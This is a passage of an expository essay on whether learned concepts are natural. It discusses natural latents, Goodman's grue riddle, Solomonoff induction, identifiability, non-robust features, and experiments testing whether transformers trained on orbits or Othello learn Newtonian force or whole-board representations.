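Grouping works less well for quantities that vary continuously. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two sets of rolls, but the approximation is loose when the error is measured in bits. From a thousand flips of her coin, Carol can estimate a bias near one half to within about 1.6 percentage points. If she rounds the bias much more finely than that, she can't determine the rounded value from either batch. If she rounds it much more coarsely, both batches contain further information about where in the interval the bias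 lies, so they are not independent given the rounded value. More flips don't remove the conflict, because the rounding needed for independence becomes finer as fast as her estimate does. The same difficulty arises for a gas that could be at any temperature in a range, which is why the example above allowed only two temperatures.

One way to accommodate such cases is to let the latent be noisy. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives an earlier version of the result, in which Alice can compute her latent from Bob's only if independent random noise is added. Wentworth and Lorell preferred the stricter, noise-free version. For a time they believed it excluded no cases, because they thought they had proved that wherever a noisy natural latent approximately exists, a noise-free one does too. A correction to the online version of *Natural Latents* withdraws that proof because of a "fatal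 flaw" and describes the problem as still open.

### What the two observers must already share

The theorems begin after Alice and Bob have agreed about two things, and critics of the hypothesis have concentrated on both.

The mathematics requires observers to make the same predictions about the same observables. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) uses pressure to ask whether natural abstractions depend on one's goals. An observer who could measure individual molecules, or who cared where each one was, might have little use for pressure. In a simple game, two players with small memories each change the colours of squares on a six-by-six board. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the rim white and the middle black. Because their goals differ, the first player needs a concept of the top half and the second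 needs a concept of the rim.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that if both play on one board, each has to predict the other's moves and so has reason to learn both concepts. This is a good reply for learners that share an environment and need to predict most of what happens in it. Language models trained on similar collections of text come close to this, but it is less clear that a learner with unfamiliar senses and purposes would. Agreement also does not make predictions correct. If Alice and Bob had both learned from thermometers that read two degrees too high, they could share a natural latent and be wrong about the gas's temperature.

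They must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 on a line or both near −1, each with a small random error drawn from the same bell curve. Either particle's position reveals which situation holds, so that fact is a natural latent. But a physicist could describe the same system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them. Only the midpoint reveals which situation holds, and the two new variables are independent, so there is no correlation between them for a latent to explain.

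Wentworth answers that physics supplies the right way to divide a system. Influences spread from place to place, so it makes sense to divide by location, and any learner whose senses receive information locally will do so. The critics who raised the problem were not convinced, because physicists use midpoints and distances all the time. A reader commenting on another post on *Natural Latents* raises a related worry about circularity, which is that showing "dog" to be a natural latent requires choosing which features of which animals to examine, and that choice may already rely on the concept of a dog.

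Lewis's problem about vocabulary, which he solved by positing natural properties, recurs here as the problem of choosing observables. Locality is a reasonable answer for gases and gears, but it is an added premise about the world, and that premise supports realism more than the theorem does. The choice is harder for text, since nobody has shown that words or documents are the right units in the way that regions of space might be.

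### Equal information, different concepts

Even when a natural latent exists and everyone agrees on the observables, it is unique only up to invertible recoding. If two patches of a spinning gear each reveal its speed of rotation, *s*, and its absolute temperature, *t*, the natural latent is the pair (*s*, *t*). But the pair (*s* × *t*, *s* ÷ *t*) contains the same information, because speed and temperature can be recovered from it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the familiar pair to the strange one. Goodman's "grue" is a recoding of this sort. A person who calls speed a natural concept usually means more than that it is part of a body of information that can be recoded in endless ways.

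The hypothesis itself is more ambitious, since Wentworth expects a roughly discrete set of concepts rather than a continuum of mixtures. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that this would mean a single natural theory for each phenomenon, although science contains rival schools. But rival theories can share a concept while disagreeing about what explains it, which weakens the objection. The commenter proposes a more modest alternative, that there may be several useful sets of concepts, but few enough that a search would find ours.

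Recoding also creates a practical problem, because the recoded information may be too hard to extract. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored the output of such a function instead of the temperature, his variable would determine the temperature exactly, but Alice still could not extract it. The theorems cover how much information a variable contains, not how much work it takes to use that information. People who hope that an AI system will share our concepts usually want concepts that someone could find and read.

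### The side of the road

Suppose a learner studies street scenes from a country without knowing which side of the road people drive on. Let *X*₁ be a busy scene in one town and *X*₂ a busy scene in another. Either scene shows the side, so the side is redundant. Suppose also that everything else in the scenes, such as the weather and the number of cars, varies independently from town to town. Then the side is also a mediator, and therefore a natural latent. Any other learner, whatever its interests, must have enough information to work out the side if it makes the same predictions and its own latent fully explains the connection between the two scenes.

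Yet the side is a convention. People in Britain keep to the left because the law requires it and because they expect others to do the same, but they could have settled on the right. Sweden switched from left to right on a single day in September 1967. The independence claim is therefore false of the side of the road, even though the pattern claim is true of it and the category supports many further inferences, such as which way a pedestrian should look first and which way cars go round a roundabout.

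The gas and traffic examples have the same probabilistic structure. In each, a hidden variable has two possible values (20 °C or 30 °C, left or right), each part of the data reveals which, and the parts are otherwise independent. The probabilities could be chosen to match exactly. A condition that mentions only probabilities would then hold in both cases or in neither, so no such condition can distinguish something that depends on minds, like the traffic convention, from something that does not, like temperature.

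The reference claim remains open for a similar reason. If every driver in the scenes sits on the side of the car nearer the middle of the road, then the side of the road that cars drive on and the side the steering wheel is on carry the same information, so the theorem treats them as one variable. A network's internal state might be about either, or about the traffic law that explains both.

A realist could propose a stricter test that counts a latent as mind-independent only if it also connects parts of the world that people have never influenced. Temperature would pass, since it connects regions of gas inside distant stars, and the side of the road would fail. The test is sensible, but applying it requires causal knowledge of what people have influenced, which the probabilities of the scenes alone do not provide.

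## Do prediction and compression single out one set of concepts?

Data can also leave it unclear which concept to apply to new cases. Nelson Goodman described this problem in the 1940s and 1950s with his predicate "grue", and a version of it occurs in trained networks.

### Green and grue

Suppose a gemmologist has examined 1,000 emeralds and all of them were green. Pick a future date *t*, such as 1 January 2040. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives definitions that amount to these:

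- A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is green.

Nothing has to change colour at *t*. A grue emerald that comes out of the ground in 2041 was blue all along.

All 1,000 emeralds are green, and the gemmologist examined them before *t*, so they are all grue too. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the notebook equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2041 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is. Examining more emeralds before 2040 does not help decide between them, because every further green stone is also grue. Both hypotheses give the observed colours a probability of 1, so the evidence does not change the ratio between the hypotheses'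 probabilities.

It is tempting to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define ours like this:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is grue.

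These definitions are correct. A green stone first examined in 2041 is bleen, and the first definition counts it as green. For this speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so no rule about the form of a definition can favour one over the other.

David Hume asked why we should expect past regularities to continue at all. Goodman set that question aside and asked which ones we should expect to continue, given that the past contains regularities in both green and grue.

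### Why prefer green?

Goodman's own answer was that predicates become entrenched through use in past predictions. People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many predictions, and have hardly ever used "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to check, and it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

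The main objection is that entrenchment depends on our history. A community that had always predicted in terms of grue could apply Goodman's rule and expect blue emeralds in 2041. A realist can't accept this relativity, though Goodman did. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that the rule misdescribes science, because an old theory patched with many special exceptions would be better entrenched than a simple new theory that fits the same facts. The rule also gives little guidance about a new concept in a network, such as the unnamed hospital cluster, which has no record of past predictions.

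W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) attributes our preference for green to an innate flair for natural kinds. People and other animals are born with a sense of which things are more alike than others, a similarity spacing, and they expect similar things to behave similarly. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine presumes that natural selection produced this sense, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities well enough for our simplest inductions to succeed. He thought the sciences gradually replace this innate sense with standards of similarity drawn from their own theories.

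Natural selection can explain why we notice greenness, but all of that selection took place before *t*. Ancestors who grouped things by grue would have found the same food and avoided the same predators, so our ancestors' survival is no evidence about 2041. Quine's explanation relies on evolutionary biology, which relies on induction, and he did not claim to justify induction from outside science. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that even if we have good reason to trust our innate groupings, other groupings that we find unnatural may be projectible too.

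Scorzato requires a theory to list the quantities it assumes we can measure directly, to block tricks like Lewis's all-purpose predicate *F*, which would make any theory look simple. A single direct measurement must give a central value and a convex region of error around it, as when a thermometer reads 20 °C give or take one degree. A result of "either about 20 °C or about 30 °C" doesn't qualify, because the gap between the two ranges means the region isn't convex.

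Suppose someone first examines a green emerald at midnight on the date *t*, with a clock that may be a minute off. In terms of colour and time, the result is one small region, green between 23:59 and 00:01. In terms of grue and time, it splits into two pieces, because the stone is grue if the true time was before midnight and bleen if it was after. A convex region that covers both pieces would also include blue stones, which the measurement ruled out. So the grue theorist must either accept less accurate measurements or derive grue from colour and time, which takes an extra step.

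Scorzato argues that building a detector that responds directly to grue, and is as precise as ours, would make the theory more complex. It would require new physical laws and at least one additional measurable quantity, since the grue theory still has to describe the many objects that stay green. He measures a theory's complexity by the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that preserve its logical content and the precision of its measurements.

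Unlike entrenchment and evolution, this breaks the symmetry between the two vocabularies. But it relies on a claim about what our instruments respond to that we know by induction. So far, a colour meter has given one reading for green things and another for blue things, and it has also given one reading for grue things and another for bleen things. To say that it measures green, we must already expect it to work in the same way after *t*, with "the same way" understood in our terms. Scorzato would not regard this as a failure, because he aims to describe how scientists choose between theories and explicitly declines to show that their choices will succeed. A realist who wants to infer that green is a real property needs to show this as well.

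### How much the choice of language matters

Many people first respond to the riddle by saying that "all emeralds are green" is simpler, but whether it is depends on the language used to state it. Simplicity is usually made precise as the length of a description in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them, and the same idea applies to hypotheses. A program has to be written in some language, and while the green hypothesis is shorter in a language with basic symbols for green and blue, the grue hypothesis is shorter in one with basic symbols for grue and bleen.

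A standard result called the invariance theorem limits how far languages can disagree. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) and *K*ᵥ(*x*) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print *x* in two general-purpose languages, U and V. Then, for every *x*,

*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. The proof is short. Write an interpreter for V in the language U. Anyone who has a program in V can put the interpreter in front of it and run the whole thing in U, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. As the data grow, a fixed difference becomes negligible in proportion to the total.

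For emeralds, however, the fixed difference never becomes negligible. Suppose the green hypothesis takes 10 bits in our language and the grue hypothesis takes 40, and that the lengths are reversed in the other language. Suppose each speaker halves the initial probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit. Then we start out favouring green by about a billion to one (2³⁰ to 1), and the other speaker favours grue by the same odds. Since every emerald observed before *t* fits both hypotheses equally well, we will both be just as confident on the last day of 2039 as we were at the start, however many emeralds the notebook records.

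Evidence can overcome the difference when the hypotheses disagree about cases we have already observed. If each observation favours the better hypothesis by a tenth of a bit on average, 300 observations offset a 30-bit handicap. But the handicap can be much larger. A 1,000-character interpreter, at 8 bits per character, takes 8,000 bits, nearly five times what the hospital cluster saved. In a language with a single built-in symbol for the hospital's entire table of findings, describing the cluster would save nothing.

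We would rightly call such a language contrived. But the grue speaker would say the same of ours, so this reply needs a standard for judging languages that comes from neither of them. Lewis's natural properties would provide one, if we assume that there are any. The size of a modern training set doesn't settle the matter either, because only observations that distinguish the candidate hypotheses count, and trillions of tokens may include none that distinguish a particular pair.

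In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that was meant to avoid relying on any particular assumption about the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains a version of it. List every probability model μ₁, μ₂, … that a computer could calculate, give each a positive weight *w*ᵢ, with weights that add up to no more than 1, and predict with the weighted average

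*M*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*).

Since this sum includes the term *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*), *M*(*x*) can't be smaller than that term. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(*x*) − log₂ *w*ᵢ.

The left side is the average's total loss on the data, measured the same way as a language model's loss. So on any data, the average's loss exceeds model *i*'s by at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ bits. If the best model has a weight of one in a billion, the average's total loss is at most about 30 bits higher than that model's, however long the sequence.

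This guarantee limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so it permits the mistake that Goodman described. If the weights favour grue over green by a billion to one, the average predicts perfectly until 2040. It gives the first green emerald after that a probability of about one in a billion and loses 30 bits on it. Afterwards it predicts green.

Sterkenburg also explains why no one could run this predictor. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can eventually succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable method, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones that it never learns to predict. At each step, we calculate the probability the method gives to each digit and choose a digit that received no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the method's log loss is at least one bit at every step.

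Sterkenburg relates this to a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The bias helps in some possible worlds and hurts in others. It can come from the choice of inputs. An image classifier that receives no dates cannot form a variable for grue, so it will go on treating green stones alike after 2040. A language model receives dates, so whatever keeps it from grue-like generalisations must come from its architecture, its training procedure or the other things it has learned.

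### Two sets of hidden factors

Grue combines a thing's colour with whether someone examines it before *t*, and we can combine other ordinary variables in the same way. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense and half in the present, and that tense is independent of whether the subject is singular or plural. Call a sentence "pasular" if it is singular and past, or plural and present. A sentence's tense then follows from whether it is plural and whether it is pasular. Half of all sentences are pasular, and being pasular is independent of being plural. So a model of text with the hidden factors "plural" and "pasular" can give every sentence exactly the same probability as a model with "plural" and "past". Unlike predictions based on green and grue, which will differ in 2040, the predictions of these two models will always be the same.

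With continuous factors there are infinitely many such alternatives. Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc, choosing its size and brightness from two independent Gaussian distributions. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the size and brightness, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance of the point (*z*₁, *z*₂) from the origin, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

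*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

Like size and brightness, *u* and *v* are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. We can recover the size as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and the brightness as (*u* − *v*)/√2. A network that draws the discs from *u* and *v* can therefore produce exactly the same distribution of pictures as one that draws them from size and brightness. It need not be larger, because a network's first layer usually multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, and the rotation only changes those numbers.

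So we cannot use the loss or the code length to choose "size" over "size plus brightness", even with more pictures. The difference appears only when someone uses the variables for something else. An engineer who turns *u* down to dim the disc will find that the disc also shrinks.

Statisticians call a latent variable identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, perhaps up to harmless changes such as rescaling. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem also affects non-Gaussian factors. They considered networks meant to learn, without labels, one variable for each independent factor behind the data. Whenever there are two or more continuous factors, infinitely many alternative sets of variables mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution of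 the data unchanged. We can construct one by stretching each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating, and reversing the stretching. They conclude that learning the intended factors without labels is impossible unless the models and the data both meet further assumptions.

Other results identify latents by adding such assumptions. An older one assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. For example, two independent factors that are each spread evenly over the same interval fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a point at the far right must be halfway up. The rotated variables are therefore not independent, and anyone looking for independent factors can reject them. This works only if the mixture is linear, because otherwise the stretching trick can be used again.

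Khemakhem and colleagues, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), allow nonlinear mixtures but require another observed variable, such as a time or a class label, that changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose the disc program has a second setting in which the variance of the size is 4 and the variance of the brightness is still 1. In that setting, the covariance of *u* and *v* is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Among rotations, size and brightness are the only pair that is independent in both settings, apart from reversing their signs or swapping their order. If both variances had risen to 4, every rotation would still have given independent variables. For nonlinear mixtures, the theorem requires the extra variable to change the distributions in enough different ways.

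This gives realists some encouragement, because a factor's varying separately from the others when circumstances change is a reason to prefer it beyond its fit to one body of data. But the method assumes that the real factors are independent within each setting, which is often false. If larger discs tended to be brighter, a search for independent variables would find some mixture of size and brightness instead of the two properties themselves. The linear mixture that *I Predict Therefore I Am* derives for next-token predictors has the same limitation, since separating it into individual concepts takes further evidence.

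As with the gear's speed and temperature, prediction determines only the information that the variables carry together. Predictive success therefore supports the pattern claim for the whole set, but it supports the kind claim for "size" no more than it does for "size plus brightness".

### Useful features that people cannot see

Philosophers and mathematicians constructed the strange alternatives discussed so far, but image classifiers seem to acquire strange features of their own. In a well-known example that Buckner describes, researchers changed the pixels of a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Images made to fool one network often fooled others too, even into giving the same wrong label. This was evidence against many researchers'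 initial assumption that each network was reacting to accidental noise in its own training data.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny alterations to images so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled the images to match the mistake. A picture that people still saw as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, yet it did well on unaltered photographs it had not seen. It must have learned features from the alterations that also tend to appear in photographs of real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed such features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

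They called these features non-robust because a very small change to an image can make them point to the wrong category. Several research groups published responses, and Buckner reports that even the sceptics replicated and extended the findings. One respondent, Gabriel Goh, distinguished two types of non-robust feature. Some consist of many weak signals that would add up to a useful and robust feature, as a texture might. Others blend a robust, useful feature with a useless one, and a scientist could replace these with the useful part.

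Buckner connects the findings to Goodman's riddle. Non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, since they have no place in our innate sense of similarity, but they predict the labels of unseen photographs. They are a stronger challenge than grue because a network that doesn't use them gets more photographs wrong, while no one has ever seen a prediction using grue succeed where one using green failed.

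It does not follow that the features are properties of cats. Buckner argues that a useful feature may be an artefact, something the processing method adds to the signal. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the result overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner also recalls a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine. While he lived there, the disturbance was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

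A feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand why a mating display works. Deep networks might likewise detect real properties that we lack the senses or the memory to grasp. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids, which may resemble non-robust features in being real but beyond our grasp.

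The contrast between artefacts and hidden properties can obscure another possibility, that a feature tracks a real property of the data but not of the things the data depict. Suppose people usually photograph their cats indoors in poor light, where cameras produce grainier pictures. A feature that responds to grain would predict "cat" in unseen photographs from the same source. The grain really is in the photographs, but it is not a property of cats. The pattern claim would be true of the feature, and we would be mistaken only if we took the claim to be about the animals.

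One of the three ways Buckner proposes to investigate a feature is to trace it to its cause. Researchers traced a faint checkerboard pattern in computer-generated images to the spacing of one of the network's operations, then reduced the pattern by changing that operation. Another way is to look for the same feature with very different methods. Adversarial images fool many networks, which is evidence of this sort, but it is weak evidence if the networks learned in similar ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues varied the way of learning and found that non-robust features useful for ordinary classification were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests that many of the features are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. They may still be in the images, just as a bird's plumage has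 extra contrasts that the human eye cannot use.

Buckner's remaining test is intervention. If researchers could change a pattern that a network had found in a protein, and so make the protein fold as they chose, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was not an artefact. Medicine that stopped the migraine disturbance, by contrast, would not change the forest. The test also separates "size" from "size plus brightness" when someone can control size and brightness independently. A network can predict accurately without passing this test, and researchers have used planetary orbits to check whether a network that predicts motion well has learned anything about the force that causes it.

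## Can a model predict well without the property that explains the data?

A model can predict well without the property that explains the data, and sometimes leaving out a real cause improves its predictions. Including the cause means estimating the size of its effect from limited data, and errors in that estimate can harm the predictions more than ignoring the cause would.

### When leaving out a cause improves prediction

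Suppose rainfall and a trace mineral in the soil both affect the yield of a crop. If we measure everything from its average, the yield of a field is

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + ε,

where *x*₁ is the rainfall, *x*₂ is the level of the mineral, and ε is random noise with variance σ². Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected squared error of a prediction into the noise itself, the squared bias that comes from using the wrong model, and the variance that comes from estimating coefficients on a finite sample. Dropping the mineral adds bias but leaves one coefficient fewer to estimate. If the two causes are uncorrelated and we have data from *n* fields, dropping the mineral adds β₂² · Var(*x*₂) to the average error, and keeping it adds about σ²/*n*. The smaller model therefore predicts better when

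β₂² · Var(*x*₂) < σ²/*n*.

If β₂ is 0.1 and both variances are 1, the left side is 0.01, so leaving out the mineral improves the predictions whenever we have fewer than 100 fields. With 50 fields, dropping it adds 0.01 to the error and keeping it adds 0.02. With 1,000 fields, keeping it adds only 0.001, so the true model predicts better. Correlation between the causes raises the threshold. If rainfall and the mineral have a correlation of 0.9, rainfall accounts for most of the mineral's variation, and the smaller model predicts better up to about 526 fields.

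The mineral affects the crop no matter how many fields we have measured. Shmueli therefore endorses Hagerty and Srinivasan's warning that we cannot validly infer that a model is truer from its better predictions. The inference is safer when we already know the causal structure. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reports simulations that compared statistical models sharing the same causal assumptions. When those assumptions were right, models that predicted new data better nearly always estimated the causal effect better too, but when the assumptions were wrong, models that predicted better sometimes estimated the effect worse.

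### How realists and instrumentalists read the calculation

Lin (2024) points out in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* that, given the same models, an instrumentalist asks which will predict best, while a realist asks which is true. With 50 fields, the instrumentalist should drop the mineral from the model. The realist can agree that this improves the forecast and still insist that the mineral is a cause.

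Statisticians use different rules for choosing a model that predicts well and for identifying the true model. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both favour models that fit the data and penalise each adjustable coefficient, but BIC's penalty grows with the sample size. If a coefficient is really zero, AIC will keep it about 16% of the time, even in a very large sample, whereas BIC's error rate falls towards zero. BIC is therefore better for finding the true model when it is among the candidates. For prediction, AIC is better when none of the candidates is true, but BIC is better when one of them is. Even an instrumentalist, who cares only about prediction, may therefore need to judge whether the candidates include the true model.

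More data eventually settle whether the mineral matters, but no amount of data can settle Lin's other example. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, which measures how finely matter is divided, from the jittering of particles in a fluid and from the way their density falls with height. If matter consists of atoms, the two estimates must agree. If it does not, they could still agree by coincidence, and every observation would be the same, so no method can give the right answer in both cases.

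Lin's realist infers that atoms exist as long as the estimates agree. If we plot each possible pair of values as a point on a plane, this method errs only in atomless worlds that lie exactly on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. It is right "almost everywhere", and Lin suspects that realists and anti-realists disagree most deeply about whether that is good enough. Anti-realists want a method that would reach the truth everywhere, so they suspend judgement about atoms. The geometry alone should not persuade them, because we need a further premise to conclude from the diagonal's lack of area that the actual world is unlikely to lie on it.

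Engineers face a related problem when they choose among networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that one training procedure can produce many predictors that have similar error on held-out data but generalise differently, and that engineers cannot tell them apart by testing on more data of the same sort. However, experimenters can set a new task, on which the predictors may differ.

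### A network that predicts planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse, as Kepler described. On new systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that repeats each planet's last position.

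Isaac Newton explained Kepler's ellipses by a force. The sun attracts a planet with strength

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe. It is easiest to follow for Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board:

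1. Choose the states that a learner should use, in this case the boards.
2. Make many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for instance by giving each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on each dataset, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Check across the copies whether sequences that lead to the same board get the same label, and whether sequences that lead to different boards often get different ones.

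Because the labels are random, boards outside the small dataset have no correct label. The probe measures whether the network generalises board by board. This differs from testing whether a simple classifier can read the board from the network's internal values, since a network may contain information that it does not use when it learns something new.

For orbits, a state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, labelled with simple functions of the state, and compared the network with a predictor that received the true state. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

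They also trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of them, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), left out distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

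The results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a search like this always returns some formula. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the masses from positions. This could make the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues largely allowed for it. In the first force test, they rescaled the forces within each orbit. In the second, they supplied two true forces from every system they tested, leaving only the distance to change the answer within a system.

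A smaller test used three language models that were current in mid-2025 and have since been superseded: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models had been trained on a lot of text about gravity. A model that has learned a law from text may still fail to recognise a case of it in a list of numbers.

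### Legal moves without the whole board

Five types of network trained on Othello each chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. On the probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer among them scored 0.70 for treating sequences with the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legally therefore did not make the transformer generalise according to the board.

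The experimenters also used a simpler world, in which a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every network's top-ranked move was always legal. But the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68 on the probe, while an LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves were legal next, since this was all the training task required. The probe results supported this, as the transformer's score for distinguishing different boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct boards, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

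This seems to conflict with the finding of Rofin and colleagues that a network trained on Othello keeps track of even the squares that are irrelevant to the next move. Both can be true if the network contains this information but the information has little influence on how it generalises from a few examples. Training on Othello also helped considerably when the new task had more data. After further training to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It had learned something useful about the board, but not a representation of the whole board that it would apply to any new question.

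### Kepler or Newton from the same data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to three missing inductive biases. The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own label, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these labels reached an R² of only 0.86. Either using fewer bins or using the coordinates directly helps.

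A network that uses direct coordinates also needs the second bias, stability. Small errors accumulate when the network repeatedly predicts from its own output, which made the simulated planets fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from such errors.

With both repairs, the network still did not settle on forces, and the third bias, locality in time, made the difference. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the current position, the one before it and the acceleration. For a short time step Δ*t*,

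***r***(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2***r***(*t*) − ***r***(*t* − Δ*t*) + ***a***(*t*)Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions must calculate the third term to predict well, but one that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on orbits of a single planet, then measured how well a linear readout could recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

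| Positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Error in predicting later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

The network that represented force most clearly made worse predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Similarly, the crop model that omitted a real cause did better because it was less exposed to estimation errors.

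Neither network was wrong about the planets, which do move in ellipses in these simulations. Because the sun's pull had the same strength at a given distance in every run, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its ellipse. If a second planet passed nearby, the first would leave its ellipse, but a physicist could account for this by adding another force. Newton's law also explains why the orbits are ellipses, and the explanation doesn't work in reverse. A realist can cite both facts in favour of force, but neither affects the error on the original data. On those data, the pattern claim is true of both concepts, and an instrumentalist who wanted only to forecast these orbits would choose the ellipse.

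The network also did not learn force from the data alone. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. They describe locality as a minimal and general assumption, and it is much weaker than writing the law of gravity into the network. But the experimenters still supplied a premise about the world, as Wentworth does when he appeals to locality in space. In a field whose laws nobody knows, researchers would have to guess how much history to allow. Here, choosing the setting with the lowest error would have led them to the Keplerian model.

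### Networks that recovered known variables

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a network predicted the later directions of the Sun and Mars, as seen from Earth, from their earlier directions. The network stored its information in two variables, which were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. It had apparently moved from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred description, with an error below 0.4%, according to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019).

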